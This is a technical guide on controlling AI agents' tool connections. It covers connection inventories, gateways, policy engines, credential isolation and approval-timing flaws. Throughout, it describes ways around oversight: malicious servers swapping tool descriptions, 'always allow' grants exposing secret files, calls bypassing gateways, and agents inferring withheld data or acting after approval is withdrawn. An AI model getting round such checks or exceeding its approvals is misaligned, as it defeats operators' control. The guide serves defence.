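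Ox reduced the listings to 5,095 unique hostnames and looked up the address behind each. About 795 (15.6%) resolved outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. About 117 (2.3%) did not resolve at all, and six of those belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

Ox sells security products, and its article promotes the full study and a webinar. The study's title, *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance*, claims more than these figures can support. A server listed in a registry may have no users, and a company's agents may depend on servers that no registry lists. Hostnames also provide little information about servers that people download and run locally, or about the controls that a company applies to its agents.

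The 15.6% figure also calls for caution because a server outside the US is a problem only if the organisation's rules require data to stay in the US. For a British company such as the retailer, a server in Virginia is abroad too. The country of an address may differ from the country where the data end up, and Ox itself notes that an operator could start on a US address and later route traffic elsewhere.

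The dead hostnames are more useful for drawing up an inventory. If an agent's configuration still contains a hostname on an expired domain, whoever registers the domain will receive any requests the agent sends there. Ox does not show that any agent was still calling the six hostnames it found, but checking for dead hostnames is easy. The retailer can look up every hostname in its configuration files, remove those that no longer resolve and confirm who owns the rest.

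Internet scans come closer to measuring servers in use, since they at least confirm that a server is running. Censys found that 39.7% of the 7,697 services it could reach by numerical address were in the US, which puts about 60% outside it. Ox found that 15.6% of registry hostnames were outside the US. Both figures could be right, because registry listings and exposed servers are different populations.

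The scans disagree about the total as well. Censys had 12,520 servers in its data on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May, but it had begun collecting only on 24 April, so much of the increase may be existing servers that it had not yet found. Padilla drew on eleven sources in July and found none of them adequate alone. His last scan started from about 4,110 candidates and confirmed 296 servers; four scans together confirmed 640. Of the 464 servers in his third scan, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. He interprets this as rapid turnover, though temporary connection failures would produce the same result.

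A running server may still have no agent connected to it. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one belonged to a customer-records system that its owner had meant to keep internal, and it gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 records. None of these studies counts the connections inside a company, where most stdio servers and private network servers would be, so an organisation has to use its own searches to estimate how many connections it has missed.

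### Estimating what the searches missed

Suppose the retailer extends its inventory from the support team to the whole company. It finds 40 connections in configuration files and 30 in traffic logs. Since 24 appear in both, the retailer knows of 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 distinct connections.

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, turns the overlap into an estimate of the total. The traffic logs contain 24 of the 40 connections in the configuration files, or 60%. If they contain the same share of all connections, then the 30 in the logs are 60% of the total:

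40 × 30 / 24 = 50

By this estimate, four connections have not been found. Because the lists are so short, chance alone could move the estimated total by about five either way, so the number missed could be between zero and about nine.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a connection's presence in one does not change its chance of being in the other. Two searches of the same company will rarely be independent. Laptops managed by the IT department probably have both standard configuration files and logged traffic, while a contractor's laptop may have neither. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimate is too low. If the company had 60 connections, independent lists of this length would share 20. The managed laptops raise the overlap to 24, so the formula gives only 50.

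Dependence can also push the estimate up, because connections that appear in only one list reduce the overlap. A local server listed in a configuration file may send no traffic, and a direct call to a web interface appears in the traffic but in no configuration file. If the company had exactly 46 connections and had already found all of them, independent lists would share about 26. An overlap of 24 would still produce an estimate of 50, including four connections that do not exist. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If one list gives a hostname and the other a numerical address, and two of the 24 pairs are missed as a result, the formula gives 55.

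Sorting the connections by type before calculating removes some of this bias. Suppose that 10 of the 40 configured connections are local servers that send no traffic, and that the 6 found only in the traffic logs are direct calls. The rest are remote MCP servers, which either method could find. The configuration files list 30 of these, and the logs show 24, all of which are also in the files. The estimate for remote servers is 30 × 24 / 24 = 30, so the retailer has probably found them all. The retailer can't estimate the number of local servers or direct calls this way, because only one method can find each kind. Any remaining gaps are most likely in those two groups, which wasn't clear from the original figure of 50.

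The calculation leaves out connections that neither method can find. The company could have five connectors running in suppliers' clouds or 500, and the two lists would still contain 40 and 30 entries. The list of issued credentials might reveal some of these connectors, so it is worth adding as a third source. If the estimate is well above the known total, the search should continue, but an estimate close to that total does not show that the inventory is complete. An auditor should report the 46 known connections and the methods used to find them, and give any estimate separately.

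### Registers, triggers and records

The retailer can then compare its inventory with a register of approved servers. The NSA suggests using the MCP Registry service to enrol servers and make them available internally. Errico and colleagues, who work for companies that sell security and compliance products, propose private registries or gateways as the central point of control.

A private register is useful only if someone reviews each entry before admitting it. According to Errico and colleagues, the public MCP registry requires proof that the publisher owns the repository or domain, but does not require a code review or malware scan. They also found two unofficial Slack packages with official-looking names on a public software index when Slack had no official server. Even if a reviewer reads the published code, a remote server can run different code from what its public repository contains,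 according to The Hacker News article. For remote servers, the reviewer therefore has to rely partly on who operates them and what they can access.

The comparison produces two kinds of mismatch. A connection in the inventory but not in the register needs an owner and a decision. A server in the register but not in the inventory may have gone out of use, in which case the retailer should revoke its credential. If staff confirm that they still use it, the retailer has found a gap in its search through a connection it already knew about.

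An inventory ages quickly. Turnover among public servers does not show how fast a company's own connections change, but an annual search is clearly too slow when a user can add a server in minutes. Automated checks of configuration files and credentials can run daily, with a full comparison of all five sources every few months. Some events should prompt a new search of the affected part straight away:

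- Someone installs a new host application, or an update adds a built-in shell, browser or connector.
- A supplier announces agent features in software the organisation already uses.
- A system issues a new grant, key or service account that matches no register entry.
- Traffic logs or a network scan show an unfamiliar destination or server.
- A connection's owner leaves, or the server changes its operator or address.
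- An agent produces an effect that nobody can match to a known connection.

For each connection the inventory should record an owner, the credential, the data the connection reaches, its possible effects, and the enforcement point. The NSA would add the version, patch history and known security concerns. It also helps to note which searches found the connection and when, since the overlap calculation depends on this. Two of the retailer's entries might look like this:

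| | Payment service | File search |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of finance | None yet; head of support to confirm |
| Credential | OAuth token with `payments:write` | Staff member's laptop login |
| Data reached | Customers' payment records | Every file the staff member can open |
| Possible effects | Refunds; payments to new accounts | Puts file contents into the model's context, from which they can leave by mail |
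| Enforcement point | Gateway, with no rule on refunds | None |
| Found by | Gateway list, issued credentials | Configuration files |

The owner should be a named person who can change or remove the connection, rather than just whoever installed it. Possible effects should be based on what the credential allows, which is why the payment entry includes payments to new accounts. The enforcement point needs its own line even when the answer is "none", because a blank could mean nobody checked.

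## Placing the check on every route to a tool

The retailer's inventory lists no enforcement point for file search. It lists the gateway for the payment service, but that is accurate only if every refund request passes through the gateway. A staff member's browser and any script with a valid token can also reach the service. For each connection, the retailer has to choose where to stop a call and then deal with the other routes that could produce the same effect.

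### Five places to stop a call

A check can sit in the agent's own program, at a gateway, at the service that owns the data, in the operating system, or at the exit from the company's network. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network addresses, works at about the same level as the operating system.

| Place | What it can inspect | What it cannot reach | When it fails | Cost |
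|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | The user's request, earlier results, tool name and arguments | Calls from code that nobody connected to the check; programs that a tool starts | Depends on the developer's settings | Code changes in every agent; little delay |
| Gateway | Tool name, arguments and result | Local servers, direct web requests, shell commands, database connections | Calls through it stop, if it fails closed | An extra network step; one more system to run |
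| Service that owns the data | The record or payment itself, whatever route the request took | Other services; the conversation behind the request | Depends on the service | A policy for each service; suppliers have to cooperate |
| Operating system or sandbox | Files opened, programs started, network connections made | The meaning of an encrypted request; work in a supplier's cloud | A stopped monitor may leave programs running unchecked | Set-up on every machine; little delay |
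| Network exit | Destination and volume, plus contents if a proxy decrypts them | Local files; traffic between suppliers' clouds; laptops on other networks | Outside traffic stops, or continues by a backup route | A list of destinations to maintain; blocked traffic from other programs |

A check near the model can use more information about why the agent is acting, while a check near the effect covers more of the routes to it. Suppose the agent had a browser logged in to the payment service and used it to refund £5,000. A check on `issue_refund` in the agent's program would not run, the gateway would receive nothing, and the traffic at the network exit would look like any other encrypted visit to a website that staff use all day. Only the payment service would receive the amount and the order number in a form it could check. File search, however, needs a check on the laptop itself.

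A check fails closed if calls stop when it breaks down, and fails open if they go ahead without it. Failing closed is safer for refunds, but it protects only the route the check is on. If the gateway goes down and the agent can still send requests straight to the payment supplier, refunds will continue unchecked.

### AARM's gateway and what it leaves out

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what a product must do to check an agent's actions before they take effect. The specification allows four designs, including a gateway, and contains no measurements.

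To install the gateway, an engineer replaces the tool server's address in the agent's settings with the gateway's address. The gateway receives each call, checks its arguments against the tool's schema, adds it to the session record, and applies the policy. It can allow the call, deny it, change its arguments, refer it to a person, or hold it until more information arrives. It signs a receipt for each decision and fails closed.

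According to Errico, this design does not cover web requests made outside the protocol, raw database connections, local files, shell commands, or tools that use non-standard protocols. At the retailer, the uncovered routes include file search. The gateway also lacks the user's original request unless the host passes it on, so it may not be able to check whether the customer asked for a refund.

Errico recommends that the host send the original request when the session starts. The gateway files its records under a session identifier taken from the calls. MCP's July 2026 revision has no handshake or session identifier, so the host and an AARM gateway handling current traffic need to agree on an identifier separately. The host should attach the identifier, because a model could alter one that it passes as an ordinary argument.

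The revision's `Mcp-Name` header saves the retailer's gateway little work on order lookups. To apply the rule that limits the agent to the current customer's orders, the gateway needs the order number, which is usually only in the message body. If the gateway changes an argument that also appears in a header, it must change the header to match. An older server may not check that the headers match the body, so a gateway in front of one should read the tool's name from the body.

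Errico separately lists threats outside AARM as a whole, including attacks that overload the AARM system, deception of human approvers, and flaws inside tools. Flaws in tools matter most for coverage, because a faulty payment server can send the wrong amount even after a gateway has permitted a refund of £38. Errico also says AARM only partly addresses leaks through logs and error messages, because the data escape as a side effect of a permitted call.

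The other three designs cover some of what the gateway misses:

- **A library in the agent's program** has access to the user's request and can cover web requests, files and shell commands. It misses any code path that developers did not connect to it, and tools they added later.
- **A monitor in the kernel**, the core of the operating system, is the hardest to bypass. It can detect that a program opened a file or a connection, but not whether the agent was sending an email or querying a database. Errico therefore doesn't accept it as sufficient on its own.
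- **A hook in a supplier's agent** is for products that run entirely in the supplier's cloud, where the customer controls neither the code nor the network. The supplier must wait for the customer's decision before running the tool. If the supplier offers no hook, the customer can check only at the services it runs itself.

Errico rates resistance to bypass as high for the gateway, medium for the library and very high for the kernel monitor. These ratings are reasonable, but they are the author's judgements. The document's core requirements ban any fail-open mode, in which calls go through when the check fails, but its description of the library contradicts this by permitting such a mode while recommending against it. A buyer would be safer holding the seller to the ban.

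Even strict compliance with AARM would not solve the retailer's problem, because compliance applies to a product and not to the routes around it. AARM's test for interception is to submit an action that the policy denies and confirm that nothing happens. A gateway could pass that test every time while the file-search connection remained unchecked.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

In April, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software in seven packages that a team can install separately. Its simplest form is a check inside the agent's program. According to the *Agent Governance Toolkit* home page, a developer wraps a tool function with `govern()` and names a policy file. Each call to the wrapped function then goes through the policy engine, which can allow the call, block it or require approval.

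Calls to an unwrapped function still run without a check. Microsoft also publishes sample code for MCP in which the program requests a decision from the toolkit and, if the call is allowed, makes the call itself a few lines later. Another part of the program could make the same call without requesting a decision, so coverage depends on every developer remembering to include the request.

The policy's default setting matters just as much. The sample policy on the Microsoft home page blocks deletions, requires approval for sending email and allows everything else. At the retailer, it would allow every refund, leaving the same gap the gateway already has. The sample policy for MCP denies by default. Microsoft tells users to review and adapt its sample rules before using them in production, and warns them not to treat any built-in set as exhaustive.

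According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit denies a call if an error occurs while the engine is evaluating a policy, but allows every call if no policy is loaded. In the second case, the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies calls by default, and a command that lists the loaded policies.

The same page lists other limits. The toolkit does not track which tokens an agent holds or revoke them between tasks. Once it permits an agent to subscribe to a data stream, it does not inspect the individual messages. It also does not connect calls that are harmless alone but harmful together, because that requires rules covering sequences of calls. Its log records what the agent attempted and what the policy decided, but not whether the action succeeded. A Microsoft blog post, however, lists execution outcomes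 among the logged items, so an auditor should check which description fits the installed version.

The check itself adds little delay. Microsoft reports that evaluating a policy within one program takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, and that each message between agents on a network takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly for checking signatures and crossing the network.

In its argument for the toolkit, Microsoft cites an internal test of an agent controlled only by written safety instructions. Microsoft gave the agent 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, and 26.67% of the adversarial prompts led to a policy violation, which would be 12 of the 45. The result supports the view that instructions to a model are a weak control, but it provides no evidence about how many violations the toolkit would have stopped.

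### The shared-process objection

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that the toolkit's policy engine runs in the same process as the agent. A process is a running program, and the operating system protects its memory from other programs but not from code inside the same program. Hostile code in the agent's process could therefore change the policy engine or skip it. They also point out that checking a tool's arguments does not control what the tool does next. The tool may start another program, whose actions the policy engine never checks.

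Zou and colleagues are proposing a rival system, but Microsoft's own documents support the objection. Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware rather than operating-system isolation, and recommends containers and network rules underneath it. Microsoft also reports that the first design of one of its own agents kept the controlling program, model-written code, tools and credentials on one machine. After an incident, its engineers concluded that better checks inside the process would not have closed the gap.

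The risk of running the policy engine in the same process as the agent depends on what the agent can run. A model that only proposes calls to fixed tools can't directly alter the memory of the program around it, but an agent that writes and runs its own code might be able to, as might a compromised software library. The retailer's agent has no tool for running code, so an unwrapped function is probably the greater risk there. For a coding agent, the policy engine should be in a separate process, preferably on another machine.

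### Out-of-band enforcement

Out-of-band enforcement keeps both the policy and the decision where the agent cannot change them. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at the data company Redpanda describe a boundary between the agent's tool client and the service. Every request and response has to cross it.

At the boundary, a component called a connector translates each call into an agent, an action, a resource and the fields involved. The policy then produces a plan with three parts:

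1. A decision to deny the call, hold it or permit it.
2. A version of the request that the service may receive, perhaps with a narrower search or a lower limit on records.
3. Instructions for the response, such as which records and fields to remove before the model receives it.

At the retailer, a plan for an order lookup could return the price and delivery date but remove the customer's address. The party responsible for the data writes an owner policy that limits what any agent may do, and each agent's own policy can only tighten those limits. The head of support could bar one agent from refunds, but could not grant a permission that finance had withheld.

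The service also limits the agent through the credential. Millstone and colleagues combine the two limits as follows:

t ∈ T(C) ∩ T(Π)

Here t is a realised exchange, meaning what the service did and what came back to the agent. T(C) is the set of exchanges that the credential C allows, and T(Π) is the set that the policy plan Π allows. Every realised exchange must lie in both sets.

Suppose the retailer's credential allows refunds of any amount, but its policy allows refunds only up to the price paid. The £38 refund on order 4417 is in both T(C) and T(Π). A £5,000 refund on that order is in T(C) but not in T(Π), so the boundary stops it. If finance also approved refunds through a second payment supplier, for which the agent has no credential, those refunds would be in T(Π) but not in T(C), and the supplier would refuse them.

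The result holds only if the platform, rather than the agent, establishes which agent is calling, and if no request or response bypasses the boundary. The connector also has to describe every field the policy may need to inspect or change. Existing MCP servers often provide little of this information. Millstone and colleagues cite a count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. For the others, somebody has to write that description and keep it up to date.

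The formula applies to one call at a time, so it does not limit what the model can work out from two exchanges that each lie in the intersection. In four of the 1,065 trials that Millstone and colleagues ran with the full boundary, the agent's answer contained an exact email address that the boundary had withheld. The agent had worked it out from a visible name and the company's usual format. In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden email field and learned about its contents from the number of matching records. Each search was allowed, and the boundary removed the field from every response.

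The tests covered 71 tasks and four models in 3,621 trials, using simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking work and support requests. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took place. With written rules in the prompt but no boundary, 57.6% of trials failed, compared with 0.2% when the boundary was added. When each group of related tasks counts equally, the reduction is 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

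The boundary also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 79.1% to 60.9%, although the policy was meant to block some of those tasks. The share completed without a violation, as judged by another model, rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. The researchers chose cases in which the policy should intervene, and only five of the 71 tasks should have passed unchanged. The results are therefore good evidence that the boundary stops the forbidden exchanges it was built for, but they show little about how often it would obstruct ordinary work. They also come from a simplified prototype that did not use MCP.

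### Observing and blocking

A monitor that receives a copy of each call can report a refund but cannot stop it. A check can block the refund only if it holds the call until it reaches a decision. AARM applies this rule to suppliers' hooks, so a hook that starts a check while the tool runs does not qualify.

Millstone and colleagues compared their boundary with a model that reviewed the agent's answers and replaced unsafe ones. They tested one agent model, and 58.6% of trials failed with the reviewer, while none failed with the boundary. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls. It received each answer only after the tools had run, so even a perfect reviewer could not have removed data from the model's context or reversed a change to a ticket. The comparison was therefore a weak test of the reviewer's judgement.

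Written rules in the prompt had a similar weakness. Across the four models, they cut the share of answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but the share of trials in which protected data reached the model fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%. Someone who read only the answers would have thought the rules were working well.

Observation is still useful when an action is easy to reverse or when a new rule needs testing before it is enforced. The retailer might spend a week logging the refunds a new rule would have refused, then correct the rule's mistakes. But a rule left in observation-only mode blocks nothing, and its log entries can look much like real refusals. The inventory should record whether each enforcement point blocks calls or only observes them.

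### Keeping the credential from the agent

A program can bypass the gateway if it can reach the service directly and holds a credential the service accepts. For example, a support laptop might hold the token with `payments:write`. Its desktop application normally sends refunds through the gateway because its settings contain the gateway's address. With a changed setting or a new script, the laptop could send the same token straight to the payment supplier, which would accept it.

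The retailer can prevent this by moving the credential:

1. Store the payment supplier's token at the gateway and nowhere else.
2. Give the desktop application a different token, issued for the gateway alone. Under MCP's authorization rules, a payment server that uses them must refuse that token if it arrives directly.
3. Revoke the old tokens on laptops and in scripts, using the list of issued credentials from the inventory.
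4. If the supplier allows it, accept the gateway's token only from the gateway's network address.

A direct request may still leave the laptop, but the payment service will reject it. In the notation above, an agent that holds the credential can complete any exchange in T(C) by bypassing the boundary. Once only the gateway holds the credential, the agent's exchanges through it must also lie in T(Π). Zhou and Zhang's condition for checking controls against a policy assumed that nothing could bypass the controls. An organisation can make this true for a remote service by withholding credentials from agents.

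Millstone and colleagues' design keeps the credential behind the boundary. AARM recommends but does not require issuing a narrow credential for each action, so a compliant product may leave a broad token with the agent. Microsoft's toolkit leaves credentials to a separate secret manager, which the retailer would have to set up itself.

This method has no effect on file search, which needs no credential beyond the laptop's login. It also fails if the agent can use a browser where a staff member is logged in. The gateway also becomes a more valuable target, since anyone who takes it over gains every credential it stores.

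### One gateway or a policy engine at each service

A single gateway lets the retailer change a rule in one place, and the agents need only a new server address to use it. The gateway can also apply rules that depend on several services, such as one that compares a refund with the customer's ticket. A policy engine at the payment service could not do this alone.

Michael Schwartz, founder and chief executive of the identity software company Gluu, argues against relying on a gateway alone. Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports his talk at a 2026 conference on MCP. In his view, if a gateway is the only check, everything beyond it trusts whatever arrives. That conflicts with zero trust, the principle that a system should not trust a request just because of where it comes from. He would put a policy engine in each service. He adds that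 access may depend on matters unrelated to the agent, such as a data agreement between two organisations.

Schwartz's approach covers more routes. An engine at the payment service would check a refund whether the request came through the gateway, a script or a browser. But the retailer cannot install an engine in a supplier's cloud, so it has to use whatever limits the supplier offers. Separate engines also produce separate logs, and Schwartz accepts that people would need better ways to use them.

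Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a middle approach in which one component decides with the full context, and controls on the network, identities, machines and data each carry out their part of the decision. The action goes ahead only if every control involved confirms its part. This avoids having several engines decide on partial information, but all the controls must accept instructions from the same source. Tallam measured the decision component at under ten microseconds per decision, but has not tested the full system with a live agent.

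For most organisations, the sensible arrangement is a gateway for rules that need context, plus a few fixed limits at the services where a mistake would do the most harm. At the retailer, the gateway can check that a refund matches the open ticket. If the supplier offers the settings, the payment service can refuse any refund that exceeds the price paid or goes to a different card. Services that only look up delivery dates don't need their own policy engine.

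### Reach and stated scope

These choices depend on what the agent can actually connect to. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If a test machine can connect to an outside system, the agent can reach it, even if the test plan doesn't cover that system. Similarly, the gateway's list of four servers does not limit what a program on a support laptop can contact.

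Controls at the network exit can supply part of that limit. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* argues that no agent framework can guarantee that every agent loads its policy, so only the network can rule out unguarded paths. Aviatrix sells network security, and its argument does not apply to file search or to an agent in a supplier's cloud. The argument is persuasive for agents without a policy, because they still need the network to reach a remote service. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* recommends filtering outgoing traffic alongside process boundaries and isolated credentials, on the assumption that someone will eventually compromise the model.

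Support staff need the web, so the retailer can't block most destinations for the whole laptop. It can run the agent's program in a sandbox with narrower network access than the rest of the machine. Its enforcement points would then be as follows:

| Route | Enforcement point | What the retailer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the four remote servers | Gateway | Store the service tokens there, write the refund rule and refuse calls that match no rule |
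| Refunds by any other route | Payment service | Turn on the supplier's limits for amount and card |
| File search | Sandbox on the laptop | Allow it to open only the folder of product manuals, or remove it |
| Direct web requests from the agent's program | Sandbox on the laptop | Allow connections only to the gateway and the model's provider |

The folder restriction closes the file-search gap without requiring a decision on each call. The agent can read any manual, but it can't read the salary spreadsheet unless somebody saves a copy in the manuals folder.

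## Keeping an approval tied to what was approved

Once every refund passes through the gateway, the retailer can require a manager to approve some of them. Suppose a customer paid €90 for two pans, and one arrived damaged. At 10:00 a manager approves the agent's proposal to refund €40, but the agent's laptop loses its connection before the call goes out. The customer telephones, and at 10:10 a staff member who doesn't know about the proposal refunds the same €40. The agent's call goes out at 10:20. It still has the correct order, amount and card, so the gateway forwards it and the customer receives €80.

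This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, in which a program checks a condition and later acts as though it still held. The term comes from operating systems, where a program might check that it has permission to open a file and then open it by name. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a file name is not a stable reference, because it can point to a different file by the time of the second step. Operating systems reduce the problem by getting a direct reference to the file early, or by combining the check and the use in one operation.

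Agents tend to leave a longer gap because the model may take seconds to choose its next call, and a person may take minutes or hours to approve it. In that time, the tool, the call's arguments, the state of the world, or the policy or grant behind the approval can change.

### Tools that change after approval

The NSA found that a trusted server's capabilities can often change without a new approval, and that users often don't learn of it. The supplier may only be making small improvements in the background, but a service that was harmless when a user approved it could later reach sensitive data without any review. The NSA also describes a demonstration involving WhatsApp, in which a server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after its second use.

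MCP has no built-in way to verify that a tool definition is still the one somebody approved, and *MCP-38* reports that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 37,160 version changes across 8,900 servers in a public registry, but could compare only their descriptions, package names and network addresses because the registry keeps no versions of the tool definitions themselves. An organisation that wants to know whether a tool has changed therefore needs its own copy of each definition it approves.

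### Approvals that cover too much

A standing approval permits future calls as well as the current one. Muncaster reports that Ox Security tested one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A malicious MCP server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". No further prompt appeared when the server then requested and received a sensitive file, such as a `.env` file, which often contains passwords and keys. According to Ox's summary, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour once a user grants always-allow, and that the model's detection of malicious content is a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary.

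Both sides have a point. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists what "Yes, and don't ask again" does for each type of tool. But a user looking at a request for a harmless file probably isn't thinking about passwords, and the software recorded a much broader approval than the user meant to give. Ox ran the test with Haiku 3.5, an old model, and a newer one might refuse the second request more often, but by Anthropic's own account nobody should rely on that.

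An agent product can do more than the user approved, even when the approval is for a single action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, nothing changed between approval and execution, but the product did something the approval did not cover. In one case, the user approved a command on screen and the product ran it with additional arguments that the screen had hidden. In another, the user approved a plugin at a specific version and the product loaded the latest code from a branch with the same name.

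In the other five advisories, an approval remained in effect after a later change. For example, a user approved an MCP server's entry in a configuration file, and the approval still applied after someone edited the command in that entry. The 17 cases met strict selection rules, so they show that these failures occur in real products but not how often.

Software for building agents varies in how it ties an approval to the action approved. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval feature matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and the OpenHands kit runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rereads the approval policy or the outside state when the tool runs. OpenAI's kit ties the decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. A buyer can ask a supplier which of these methods its product uses.

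### TOCTOU-Bench and later tests

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made the first dedicated study of the problem in language-model agents. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, started from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They removed tasks about malicious instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then checked these by hand and found 56 in which one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. A task counted if the problem was possible, even if nobody had exploited it.

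They tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage a check followed by a later action | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 of 66 |
| State integrity monitoring | A model labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor halts the agent when it is about to use such a pair | Found 25% of vulnerable tasks in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans |
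| Tool fusing | Software joins a risky pair into one operation | The gap between the two calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% can't be on the same basis as the 83% of plans (55 of 66) that were vulnerable before rewriting, so the drop is more informative than the percentages themselves.

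The monitor performed poorly, scoring 0.62 on the reference sequences and 0.57 on the agent's plans, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Lilienthal and Hong attribute this to the monitor's reliance on tool descriptions alone, without the user's request or the agent's plan. Tool fusing worked much better, but it removes only the time the model spends between two calls, so it can't remove the retailer's 20-minute gap between a manager's approval and the payment.

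Research is still thin. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, placed only two papers in this category, *Mind the Gap* and a study of browser agents. In the browser study, Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed while the agent was planning, and found the problem across the group. The changes included a pop-up covering a button, a price that refreshed, and a one-time code that expired. Their remedy checks the page just before the agent acts and cancels the action if a relevant part has changed, which cuts the time between check and action from seconds to around a tenth of a second.

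They define the vulnerability with two conditions:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state when the agent checks, s_u is the state when it acts, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The world must have changed, and the action must now refer to something different. These conditions fit a click that lands on an advertisement, but not the double refund. The agent's call refers to the same order, the same €40 and the same card at 10:00 and at 10:20. By 10:20, however, the retailer no longer owes the customer the money. Santos-Grueiro calls such a fact a premise, meaning something the approval depends on that is outside the request.

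### Withdrawn approvals

The manager might also change her mind at 10:10, or finance might tighten the refund rule. One of the 17 advisories describes a queued action that still ran after the operator had tightened the policy.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks with a written instruction to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs the agent finished with an unauthorised effect when nothing outside the model blocked it.

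| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface refused some requests. Without a signal, the agent could not detect some changes. Its ordinary tools would have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, but even the strongest models often missed those.

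A timely notice almost solved the problem for the three strongest models, but somebody has to send it before the agent acts, and the staff member on the telephone didn't know there was anyone to notify. A status tool helped only when the model used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. Ordinary measures of task success don't detect this failure. In another test, on three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, four of the five models lost permission to make a change but made it anyway in every run, and the official scorer gave them full marks.

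The retailer therefore needs checks that don't depend on the model. (An instruction that someone has revoked can also stay in an agent's memory, which calls for other controls.)

### Fixing the tool definition

The first remedy is to record exactly what somebody approved. When the retailer admits a server, the gateway saves each tool's name, description, argument schema and annotations, and computes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any character of the input changes. Each time the gateway receives a new tool list, it recomputes the hashes and holds calls to any tool whose hash differs until someone reviews the change. It should hash each tool separately rather than the whole list, because MCP allows the list to vary with the caller's permissions.

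For a local server, the retailer can also pin the software package to an exact version and verify the package's hash before starting it. A remote server's operator can change the code behind a tool without changing its definition, so the definition's hash will still match. *ProbeID* (2026) tests for this by sending a tool the same probe calls at intervals and comparing the results with those from when the tool was admitted. In one experiment with 16 tasks and tools that changed after admission, 93 of 1,476 calls (6.3%) were corrupted without the check and 20 of 1,159 (1.7%) with it.

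Probes also miss some changes. In a separate test, *ProbeID*'s check refused only three of seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded probe, too few to set a useful threshold. Probes can also cause false alarms, as when one tool's output changed because of the machine running the measurements. The retailer could probe `find_order` safely, but a probe of `issue_refund` would have to use a test account because that tool moves money.

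The retailer also should not re-examine only the servers that have changed before. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that this approach misses some descriptions that need another look. It recommends tying each approval to the content reviewed and also checking every server periodically.

### Binding the permit to one call

The second remedy ties the permit to a particular call. The permit should name the server, the tool's hash, the arguments, the agent, and the person the agent is acting for. Before forwarding the refund, the gateway checks that all of these match the request. If the agent changes €40 to €400, or another agent presents the same permit, the check fails.

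The gateway should convert every request to a standard form before hashing it, because one program may write an amount as 40 and another as 40.00, and harmless differences like this in the arguments will otherwise cause refusals. It should also store everything the decision depended on. Millstone and colleagues set this requirement for calls held for approval, though their released prototype stores only part of the call.

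Several approvals for the same order can cause a subtler error. Suppose the order record has a version number that rises with each change. A manager approves a refund at version 7. After the record changes, a second manager approves the refund at version 8 but then withdraws the approval. The gateway checks whether any approval is still live, and the first one is. It also checks whether any approval is for the current version, and the second one is. Both checks pass, although no live approval covers version 8.

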